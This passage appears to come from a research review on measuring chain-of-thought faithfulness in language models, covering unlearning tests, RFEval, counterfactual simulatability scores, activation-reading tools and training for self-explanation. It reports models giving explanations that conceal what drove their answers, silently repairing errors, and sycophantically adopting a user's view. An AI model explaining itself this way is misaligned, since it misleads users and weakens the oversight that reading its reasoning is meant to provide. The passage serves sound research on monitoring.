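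Deleting a sentence such as "cold slows spoilage" from the prompt doesn't remove that knowledge from the model, which can still use it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore edit the model itself in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They distinguish contextual faithfulness, whether the answer depends on the written text, from parametric faithfulness, whether the text matches the knowledge in the model's parameters that produces the answer.

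Their method, called FUR, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question directly and also writes a chain of thought, which the researchers split into sentences.
2. For each sentence separately, they retrain a copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less probable.
3. They check that the copy still answers other questions as before.
4. They ask the copy the original question, without a chain of thought. If its answer differs from the original model's, they count the step as faithful.

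A chain of thought counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. Across four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the share of faithful chains ranged from 22% to 71%. Tutek and colleagues ran the added-mistakes test on the same questions and got 16% to 65%. FUR gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests that editing the text often misses knowledge the model uses.

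The checks found few side effects. The altered models gave the same answers to at least 94% of other questions from the same dataset on average, and their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The unlearning affected the models' reasoning as well as their choice of letter. When the altered models wrote new chains of thought for their new answers, a language model judged that 67% to 94% of these supported a different answer from the original chain.

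Tutek and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. If the answer stays the same, the explanation may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have reached the answer another way. They also found that the answer changed more often when the unlearning was stronger (a correlation of 0.94), so the score partly depends on the strength the researchers choose. A longer chain also has more chances to pass, because unlearning only one of its steps has to change the answer.

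FUR also covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, because the researchers can assume only for these questions that the model reasons the same way both times. This excludes an important group, the questions on which writing a chain of thought changes the answer. FUR can therefore show that a chain of thought contains knowledge the model relies on, but not that writing it helped the model answer.

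### What RFEval requires

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) again edits the text, but also checks whether the model's output is internally consistent afterwards. It runs each question twice, once normally and once with a flawed argument inserted just after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so that the model continues from the argument as if it had written it.

Their definitions use the idea of a stance, which is the answer that a piece of text supports. They divide each output into reasoning, an optional explanation and a final answer, and a language model identifies the stance of each part. Two conditions then decide whether the model is faithful on that question:

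- **Stance consistency.** Each part has the same stance as the part before it or openly identifies what was wrong there. Both runs must meet this condition. In the second run, the inserted argument counts as the first part.
- **Causal influence.** Either the model's reasoning or its final answer takes a different stance in the second run from the one it took in the first.

If S stands for stance, the second condition is:

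S(new reasoning) ≠ S(original reasoning) or S(new answer) ≠ S(original answer)

Consistent reasoning isn't necessarily faithful, because a model could settle on its answer first and then write a justification to fit. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point about definitions that only compare a model's steps with the correct ones. Showing that the inserted argument influences the model's reasoning isn't enough either, because the answer might still stay the same for no stated reason.

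Han and colleagues score a question only if the inserted argument opposes the stance of the model's original reasoning. If that reasoning already supported the flawed conclusion, they could learn nothing from an unchanged answer. About 73% of cases met this requirement overall, but only 47% did when the task was to judge whether a scientific paper should be accepted.

The benchmark has 7,186 items in seven tasks: code, mathematics, logic, tables, biomedical abstracts, law and paper review. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments, and screening by GPT-5 removed 1,313 of the original 8,499. In a small human check, reviewers accepted 90% of the arguments. The rate was lower for code (13 of 20 judgements) and mathematics (15 of 20).

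### One question, step by step

Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B was given a mathematics question about a shortest distance. In the first run, it reasoned that the distance was 4, explained this and chose option A. Han and colleagues then inserted an argument that the distance was 16, which was option C. The model responded that the question was about the distance, not its square, then calculated 4 again and chose A.

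The inserted argument opposed the model's original stance, so the question qualifies. The first run is consistent because all three parts support A. The second run is also consistent. The stance moves from C to A, but the model identifies the error, and everything after that supports A. But there is no causal influence, because the reasoning and the answer support A in both runs. By the formula, the model is unfaithful on this question, even though it found and explained the mistake.

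The same question shows how RFEval would score other responses. The second row is what the model did, and the others are invented.

| Response to the inserted "16" | Consistent? | Influence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 16 and answers C | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Points out the error, returns to 4 and answers A | Yes | No | Unfaithful |
| Returns to 4 without comment and answers A | No | No | Unfaithful |
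| Accepts 16 but answers A without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |

Only the model that adopts the error passes. Han and colleagues give an open correction on a legal question as an example of faithfulness, but under their formula a correction passes only if the model's reasoning or answer ends with a different stance from the original. That is difficult in tasks with just two main stances, such as "correct" and "incorrect".

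A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 gave a response of the first kind. The question was how many groups of a certain type satisfy x + x + x + x = 0 for every element x. The inserted argument wrongly excluded a group in which x + x is already 0 for every element. The model repeated the exclusion and answered 2 instead of 3. The response counts as faithful because its wrong answer follows from the wrong argument.

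### What RFEval found

Han and colleagues tested 12 open models and found 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful. Faithfulness ranged from 26% for Magistral Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Model size was a poor predictor of faithfulness, since the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored 28% and the smaller 32%. Faithfulness was lowest in code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in law (70%). Han and colleagues also compared these scores with accuracy and found at most a weak relationship.

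Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion. Without an insertion, the models were usually consistent, and Qwen3-32B passed that part of the test 99% of the time. For the gpt-oss models, more than 85% of the inconsistencies in the second run occurred at the point where the model continued from the inserted argument. The models tended to start again with a different stance without discussing the inserted one.

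Han and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics score low because a model has to repair an error to finish the problem, and often does so silently. Their breakdown of the failures suggests that open corrections, like the one above, also lower the scores. They attribute just over half of the failures in these two tasks to missing causal influence. An output that fails only that condition must be an open correction, because the model has returned to its original stance and can be consistent only if it identified the flaw. Some of these outputs may have failed another condition too, so the exact share of open corrections is uncertain. Poorly made arguments may also have lowered the scores, since the reviewers had doubts about the ones for code and mathematics.

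The scores also depend on how finely the researchers divide the text. When they checked every step of the reasoning instead of treating it as one block, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 73% to 47%. Closed models are harder to test, because outsiders usually can't insert text into their reasoning. Han and colleagues instead placed the argument in an earlier turn of a conversation. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 87% and GPT-5.1 scored 13%. GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as someone else's and criticised it, so the researchers left these results out of their main comparison.

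### The effect of reinforcement learning

For two families of models, Han and colleagues compared versions that shared an architecture but had different training.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised training only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

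Faithfulness fell by 14 points in MiMo and 10 in Olmo when reinforcement learning followed supervised training. A similar share of questions qualified before and after, so a change in which questions counted probably doesn't explain the drop. Han and colleagues suspect that the cause is the rewards, which mostly depend on the output's format and whether the answer is correct. When they applied one such reward to the outputs of DeepSeek models, inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63).

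But reinforcement learning may also make a model better at resisting bad arguments, which RFEval would count as a loss of faithfulness. Missing causal influence accounts for 69% of the failures of the MiMo model that had both kinds of training, or about 37% of its scored questions, compared with about 16% for the MiMo model that had only reinforcement learning. This difference is larger than the 12-point gap between their faithfulness scores, so at least some of the apparent decline may come from models keeping their original answers.

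Mayne and colleagues found signs of the opposite trend when they tested versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of training. They measured faithfulness by whether explanations help an observer predict the model's behavior, and found that it may increase during the later stages. Both results could be right, because a model can become harder to mislead while its explanations become more informative.

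### Should a correction count as unfaithful?

An open correction of an inserted error should not count against the model's faithfulness, because the reader can see the error, the reason for rejecting it and how the model reached its answer. It would be better to score these cases separately, as evidence that the model read the inserted argument and had grounds for rejecting it.

Written reasoning that contains a silent correction is unfaithful, even if its answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 to find the perimeter without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different perimeter, so the 13 must have come from outside the text.

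In RFEval, however, researchers insert the error into the model's reasoning. If the model then drops the inserted argument without explaining why, its text is incomplete, but this is weak evidence about the explanation it wrote in the first run, when nobody had interfered. A low RFEval score is therefore better evidence about how a model handles tampered reasoning than about how often its ordinary explanations are false.

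### Must a faithful explanation cause the answer?

All the tests that edit text assume that a faithful chain of thought affects the answer. Some researchers make this part of the definition of faithfulness. According to *CASE* (2026), a chain of thought is faithful only if the question influences the answer through that text and in no other way. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three requirements: the text determines the answer, it captures everything relevant in the prompt, and changing it changes the answer. The third is meant to exclude rationalisation, since a text can fit an answer perfectly even when the model took the answer straight from the prompt. Barez and colleagues likewise consider a step irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged.

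A text can meet the strict definition and still explain nothing. *CASE* warns that forcing the text alone to determine the answer may produce reasoning that simply reveals the answer, such as "It is the refrigerator."

In an online summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that faithfulness is valuable whether or not the model needs the explanation to reach its answer. They accept that explanations tend to be more faithful when the answer depends on them. But they expect models to do more of their reasoning internally, in a single pass through the network, so that fewer explanations will play a causal role. If an explanation had to play a causal role to count as faithful, the most capable models would eventually give almost no faithful explanations, however accurate their explanations were. Noah Siegel co-wrote both this paper and the one by Barez and colleagues, even though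 the two papers disagree.

Mayne and colleagues are right about the concept of faithfulness. A doctor may recognise measles at a glance and then explain that the rash gave it away. Deleting the explanation wouldn't change the diagnosis, but the explanation is still true as long as the rash led to the diagnosis. Lanham and colleagues also say that reasoning written after a conclusion is settled can be faithful.

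The case against Mayne and colleagues is mainly about evidence. If a model needs its text to reach an answer, the text must contain something that leads to that answer. Otherwise, the model could give the same answer after a true account, a false one or none at all, and nothing in the process makes a true account more likely. The difference also matters for monitoring, because someone who reads chains of thought to catch a harmful plan can expect to find it there only if the model has to write the plan down to carry it out.

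Reasoning text can cause an answer without accurately explaining it, though. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still got correct answers. An edit that changes the answer shows that the model used the text, but the model may have used it in a way that has little to do with what the words mean to a reader.

Some tests, such as unlearning, look for the causes that a text describes without requiring the text itself to be a cause. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They find internal concepts that are active both when a model reasons in writing and when it answers directly, then disable them and measure how far the answer's probability falls. The disabling step is necessary because they found that overlap between the two sets of concepts did not reliably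 show that the shared concepts drove the answer. A text that passes such a test may be faithful enough for a doctor checking a diagnosis, even if the model never needed to write it. It isn't faithful enough for someone monitoring a model for hidden plans, because the model could have reached the same answer without writing anything down.

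## Whether explanations help predict what a model will do

If a doctor says that a rash pointed to measles, we can guess what the doctor will diagnose in the next patient with that rash. A model's faithful explanation should likewise help us predict its answers to related questions. Tests of counterfactual simulatability check this by having a predictor use the explanation to guess those answers, then comparing the guesses with the model's actual answers.

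### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023; a different team from the one behind REV) applied this test to free-text explanations. In their opening example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca and explained that a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was factually correct but gave a false idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

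The procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write related questions that the explanation seems to bear on, ten per explanation for the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA.
3. People work out which answer the explanation implies for each new question. If it implies none, they set the question aside.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers count the matches.

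In step 3, people may use common knowledge to fill gaps. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks. Two scores follow:

precision = matching answers / questions with an implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose a model answers that a food should be kept in the refrigerator and explains that cold slows spoilage. If the explanation implies an answer to eight of ten related questions, and the model gives the implied answer to six of those eight, precision is 75%. Generality would be fairly high, since the explanation applies to milk, fish and berries. An explanation that mentioned only mushrooms would apply to a narrower range of questions.

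On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought did no better than post-hoc explanations. To test the measure, Chen and colleagues made models defend an answer they had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects bad explanations.

Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (0.012). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so noisy ratings can't account for the result. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make the models easier to predict. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a related problem in a task where models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt brought the edits closer to human reasoning, but the edits changed the decision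 less often.

### Subtracting what the predictor already knew

The 80% precision doesn't show that the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without them. Someone who knows the right answers can predict a capable model well, since it usually gives them. On closely related questions, assuming that the model will repeat its first answer may also work.

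LAS subtracts a baseline of this kind for the original question, and Mayne and colleagues do the same for altered questions. They then divide by the largest improvement that was possible, which gives the Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning that the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. They might have corrected 15 predictions in every 100 and spoiled 6. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no net benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

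An improvement from 90% to 93% also gives 0.30, which makes easy and hard prediction tasks comparable. But high baselines make the score noisy, because one extra point of accuracy adds 0.20 to NSG when the baseline is 95%, compared with about 0.03 when it is 70%. Unlike the hint tests, NSG doesn't depend on models falling for hints, so it can still be informative about models that ignore them.

### Results for 18 models

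Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets. Six contain records about people, such as heart patients, employees and bank customers, and the seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas for a self-driving car. They turned each record into a short description followed by a question with two possible answers, such as whether the patient has heart disease. The altered question usually described another real record that differed in at most two features. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as predictors.

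Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions on average, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with NSG ranging from 11% to 37%. NSG varied more between subjects, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations had no detectable benefit or made predictions worse. Larger models scored better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

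No explanation can make a model predictable if its answers vary at random. To measure this effect, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew the most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal predictor scored 78%, while the actual NSG was 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall from a perfect score for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma.

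In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rates were highest for very small models and about 7% for leading models.

GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation for a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. The same principle should have led to the same choice when the researchers swapped the sexes, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Each answer was a single sample, so chance could have played a part, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

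The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to income. In the income data, misleading cases were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age, so hidden bias doesn't seem to explain most of them.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it contains nothing specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

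| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points over borrowed ones, even when the borrowed explanations came from stronger models. Some of this advantage could come from models using their hidden reasoning to write their explanations, but the Gemma 3 models have no hidden reasoning and still had an advantage.

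The borrowed explanations also achieved 88% to 95% of the original scores. An NSG of 35% therefore doesn't mean 35% self-knowledge, because most of the score reflects reasons that another competent model would have given for the same answer. Those reasons may still be true of the model, since models trained on similar text could well use similar criteria. But only the remaining 5% to 12% of the score is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models lack.

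### Choosing the altered questions

Mayne and colleagues describe three mistakes in choosing altered questions. Changing one thing at a time can miss how features work together. Random or machine-written edits can produce nonsense, such as a medically inconsistent patient record. And if a question strays too far from the original, the predictor needs to know how the model would answer questions about something else. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting its answer on whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing what weight it would assign to the bill.

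Using real records avoids much of this, but it limits the main results to tables of features and binary answers. Mayne and colleagues also tried machine-written edits on questions about social bias, and they regard free text as an open problem. Many different free-text replies can fit the same explanation. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025). Explanations helped people predict the summaries, but left much more room for improvement on the medical suggestions. The researchers suspect that the test suits skills better than knowledge. An explanation of how a model summarises one article probably applies to the next, but the facts behind one piece of medical advice may not apply to another.

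NSG is also an average, so a model can score well even if its explanations are occasionally wrong in dangerous ways. The models in these experiments had no obvious incentive to give misleading explanations, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that did.

### People as predictors

All the predictors in the NSG results were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions based on StrategyQA, first without its explanations and then with them.

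Hong and Roth compared follow-ups written freely by language models with four kinds of controlled edit. They based the edits on pragmatics, the study of how context and implied meaning affect what people understand:

- replacing a term with a related one ("a car" becomes "a sports car")
- changing a quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds")
- adding context (the animal in question is a large wild tiger)
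- reversing an assumption (France has a president instead of a king)

Explanations raised people's prediction accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. That is an NSG of about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula, and a change this small could be due to chance. But average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The type of question affected accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, accuracy was 36% on questions that reversed an assumption and 82% on questions that changed a quantity.

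The participants' notes show that people predicted the model's answers well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded from it that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

Language-model predictors seemed to benefit much more. Their average accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weak predictor and 15 for a stronger one. The predictors could apparently decline to answer, so some of this gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, the language-model predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, which is low for yes-or-no answers. Chen and colleagues had found GPT-4 a good stand-in for people because it agreed with them about as well as they agreed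 with one another. Until more studies include people, it seems risky to assume that an NSG of 30% from language-model predictors means a similar benefit for human readers.

### Which explanations help most

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared forms of explanation. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some explanations came from the models themselves, and others from a method that hides parts of the passage to find which ones influenced the answer. The table shows how many percentage points each form added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

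| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, quoted in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Explanations rewritten in fluent prose added only about 2 points over no explanation, far less than a stiff template that quoted the sentence did. The rewriter had to produce one concise sentence, so it may have dropped details that the predictor needed.

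The large gain from chains of thought is harder to interpret, because Chen and colleagues, and Hong and Roth in an earlier paper, found no clear advantage for them over post-hoc explanations. The follow-up questions may explain the difference. They are about the same passage that the chain of thought works through, so its text may simply help the predictor find the answer. In one example, the chain of thought included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded.

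Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's chain of thought and had it predict what another model would do. Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on whose reasoning the predictor saw, which fits the results for borrowed explanations.

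### Whether the explanation settles the answer

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave much of the model's behaviour open. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, set a higher standard, sufficiency, which means that the explanation contains enough information to account for the output. Their measure, SCSuff, needs no separate predictor. Nguyen and colleagues describe these steps:

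1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The model receives the explanation and writes other inputs that could have had the same explanation.
3. The model answers those inputs.
4. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one, using the probabilities of the possible outputs.

If the explanation is that cold slows spoilage, the model might write questions about milk and berries. If it answers "refrigerator" each time, the explanation is sufficient for those questions. If it sometimes answers "pantry", something the explanation left out must also matter.

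How well an explanation predicts a model's output depends on which inputs are tested. Nguyen and colleagues proved that if a model's output can vary among inputs with the same explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, "cold slows spoilage" might be enough to predict every answer about where to store food in a kitchen, but not at a campsite, where the answer could be a stream. The researchers let the model supply the inputs so that it is judged on cases to which it applies the explanation.

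They consider this a favourable setting, yet they found that explanations were generally insufficient and that sufficiency was only weakly related to model size and accuracy. This is compatible with the positive NSG results, because explanations that raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79% are helpful but still leave it wrong 21% of the time. A low SCSuff score might also partly reflect the model's difficulty in inventing suitable inputs. If it writes a question that doesn't fit the explanation, a different answer is little evidence against the explanation.

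### Tools that read a model's activations

Researchers can also try to explain behaviour from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether three tools of this kind help predict behaviour. They first needed behaviours with known causes, so they built CHIVE, an automated system that looks for surprising responses and investigates them.

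In one case, a short program contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names evidently caused most of the errors.

For each surprising behaviour, an investigating agent runs 5 to 15 such edits, and a separate judge checks how well the edits support the agent's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as the truth, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less.

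Claude Opus 4.8 then had to estimate whether each claim was true. It always saw the transcript, and in some runs it could also use one of the tools:

- an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into labelled features

None of the tools improved on the transcript alone. This held with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. The tools sometimes helped, for example by showing that Gemma was representing a number "between min and max", but at other times they misled the predictor. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the autoencoder that writes descriptions linked the two explicitly as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the true claims.

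Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model. Such a quirk tends to appear in the activations as something foreign to the prompt, whereas the parameter names were visible in the prompt itself. CHIVE's behaviours are also fairly simple, and nobody knows how well a predictor could do without running the edits. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues still defend the tools as a source of evidence about internal states, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive. Anthropic uses such tools to assess new models, so this advice also applies to its own reports.

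### Training models to give predictive explanations

Asking a model to think about its own behaviour doesn't seem to be enough. In their earlier study of decision boundaries, Mayne and colleagues found that models didn't try to predict their own answers when writing counterfactuals, and that telling them to do so didn't help significantly. Several groups have therefore trained models for the task.

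Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for chains of thought that help another model, the simulator, predict the first model's answers to altered questions. In their main setting, the original prompt contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the altered prompt doesn't. If a chain of thought misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it. Training then makes versions that help the simulator more likely and misleading ones less likely.

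In one prompt, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed without saying that the user's opinion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, but said that it would "align with your perspective" and gave the same answer. As Hase and Potts intended, the training made the explanation more honest without removing the sycophancy.

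The simulator's score combined how often it detected a cue that had changed the answer with how often it correctly ruled out one that hadn't. This score rose by about 35 points. On sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

The improvement was much smaller, about 2 points of accuracy, when a language model wrote a varied set of altered questions. On two of the four datasets in that setting, the simulator improved even without seeing the chain of thought, so the gain there came from the model's answers becoming more predictable rather than from more informative explanations. Skill at one kind of altered question didn't transfer to the other. Training also helped little with cues that argue against an option, where the combined score rose from 53% to 57%. For cues that argue in favour of an option, it rose from 34% to 72%.

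Rewarding predictability could also encourage bad behaviour that is easy to describe. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to be consistent with their explanations, gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". An explanation that states this rule makes the model's refusals perfectly predictable and is useful for monitoring, even though the rule is poor.

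Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new cases and on planted hints, which weren't in the training data, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8's performance. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. On new cases, those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident but often wrong details.

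### Do trained models use inside knowledge?

A model that learns to predict its own behaviour may only be learning facts that any model could learn. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign that either had privileged access to its own behaviour.

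*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes giving Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role that answers questions about what the model has done, such as whether it lied or gave in to a user's opinion. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a real case of misbehaviour gets a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The observer's AUROC was 0.907 on average, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data.

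That gap is large, but an outside model with no such training scored 0.828 from the transcripts alone. The two trained outside models may therefore have done poorly for reasons unrelated to inside knowledge. The studies also tested different tasks, detecting a lie after the fact and predicting the effect of an edit.

Training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, so the explanations in the training data may gradually become out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how its original version responded when a cue was removed. They penalised changes from its original behaviour, but some still occurred. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for planted hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though it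 was trained only on explanations of the old behaviour.

Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. It disappeared when they removed the penalty and the behaviour drifted further. For the hint task, they also copied activations from one prompt into another. The changes that affected the model's answer tended to affect its explanation too (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty). This suggests that the answer and the explanation share some internal computation, which is stronger evidence of a connection than a good prediction score alone. But the explanations in all three tasks were short statements about one cue the researchers had chosen, whereas a user who asks "why?" usually wants the model to find the cause itself.

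## Whether explanations help people judge answers

Someone who asks a model a question usually wants to know whether the answer is right, and being able to predict the model's other answers doesn't tell them that. Suppose a model says to keep a food on a windowsill and explains that moving air prevents rot. A reader could correctly predict that the model would keep berries there too, and still accept the wrong answer. To help people judge answers, an explanation has to make them more willing to accept right ones or to reject wrong ones.

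### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires both the rate at which people accept right advice and the rate at which they reject wrong advice, because people can raise either one just by agreeing more or less often. In these invented results, a model advises on 100 questions and its advice is right on 80 of them.

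| | Accept right advice | Reject wrong advice | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 66 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 |
| Checkable explanation | 72 of 80 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 86 |

The persuasive explanation leads to 12 more good decisions, but readers are no better at telling right advice from wrong: with or without it, they accept right advice 20 percentage points more often than wrong advice. They do better only because they accept more of the model's advice, which is usually right. Accepting all of it would give 80 good decisions, more than readers make with the persuasive explanation. If the model were right on just 40 questions, the same acceptance rates would give 58 good decisions without the explanation and 54 with it.

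*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to grading reliance by how each decision turns out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, the person is sensible to follow the AI, but grading by outcome counts this as over-reliance whenever the AI errs. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether people follow the AI when they should expect it to outperform them. This is fairer to the individual, but researchers then have to estimate what each person should have expected. The experiments below all grade by outcome, which is good enough for comparing groups that received similar advice with and without explanations.

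### Error verifiability

Zhu and colleagues combine acceptance and rejection in one score, called v_bal. A rater, who can be a person or a language model, first judges whether an answer is right from the question and answer alone. A rater then judges it with the explanation. The first judgement sorts the answers into four groups, and v_bal is the share of correct verdicts given with the explanation, averaged over the four groups. The table shows the score for two raters who learn nothing from explanations.

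| Group | Accepts every answer | Repeats the first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, accepted at first | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, rejected at first | 0 | 1 |
| Right answer, rejected at first | 1 | 0 |
| Right answer, accepted at first | 1 | 1 |
| v_bal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also correct 90% of the time but scores only 0.5 on v_bal, because the groups of correct and incorrect answers count equally, whatever their size. A score of 1 means that raters who see the explanation always reach the correct verdict.

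Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To choose the settings, they compared these models with 19 undergraduates who judged answers to competition mathematics problems. Agreement with the students was highest when the models could reason briefly before the first judgement but not before the second, though it was still only moderate (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With this setting, however, a rater that found an error by reasoning may miss it the second time because it can no longer reason, and the miss would count against the explanation in v_bal.

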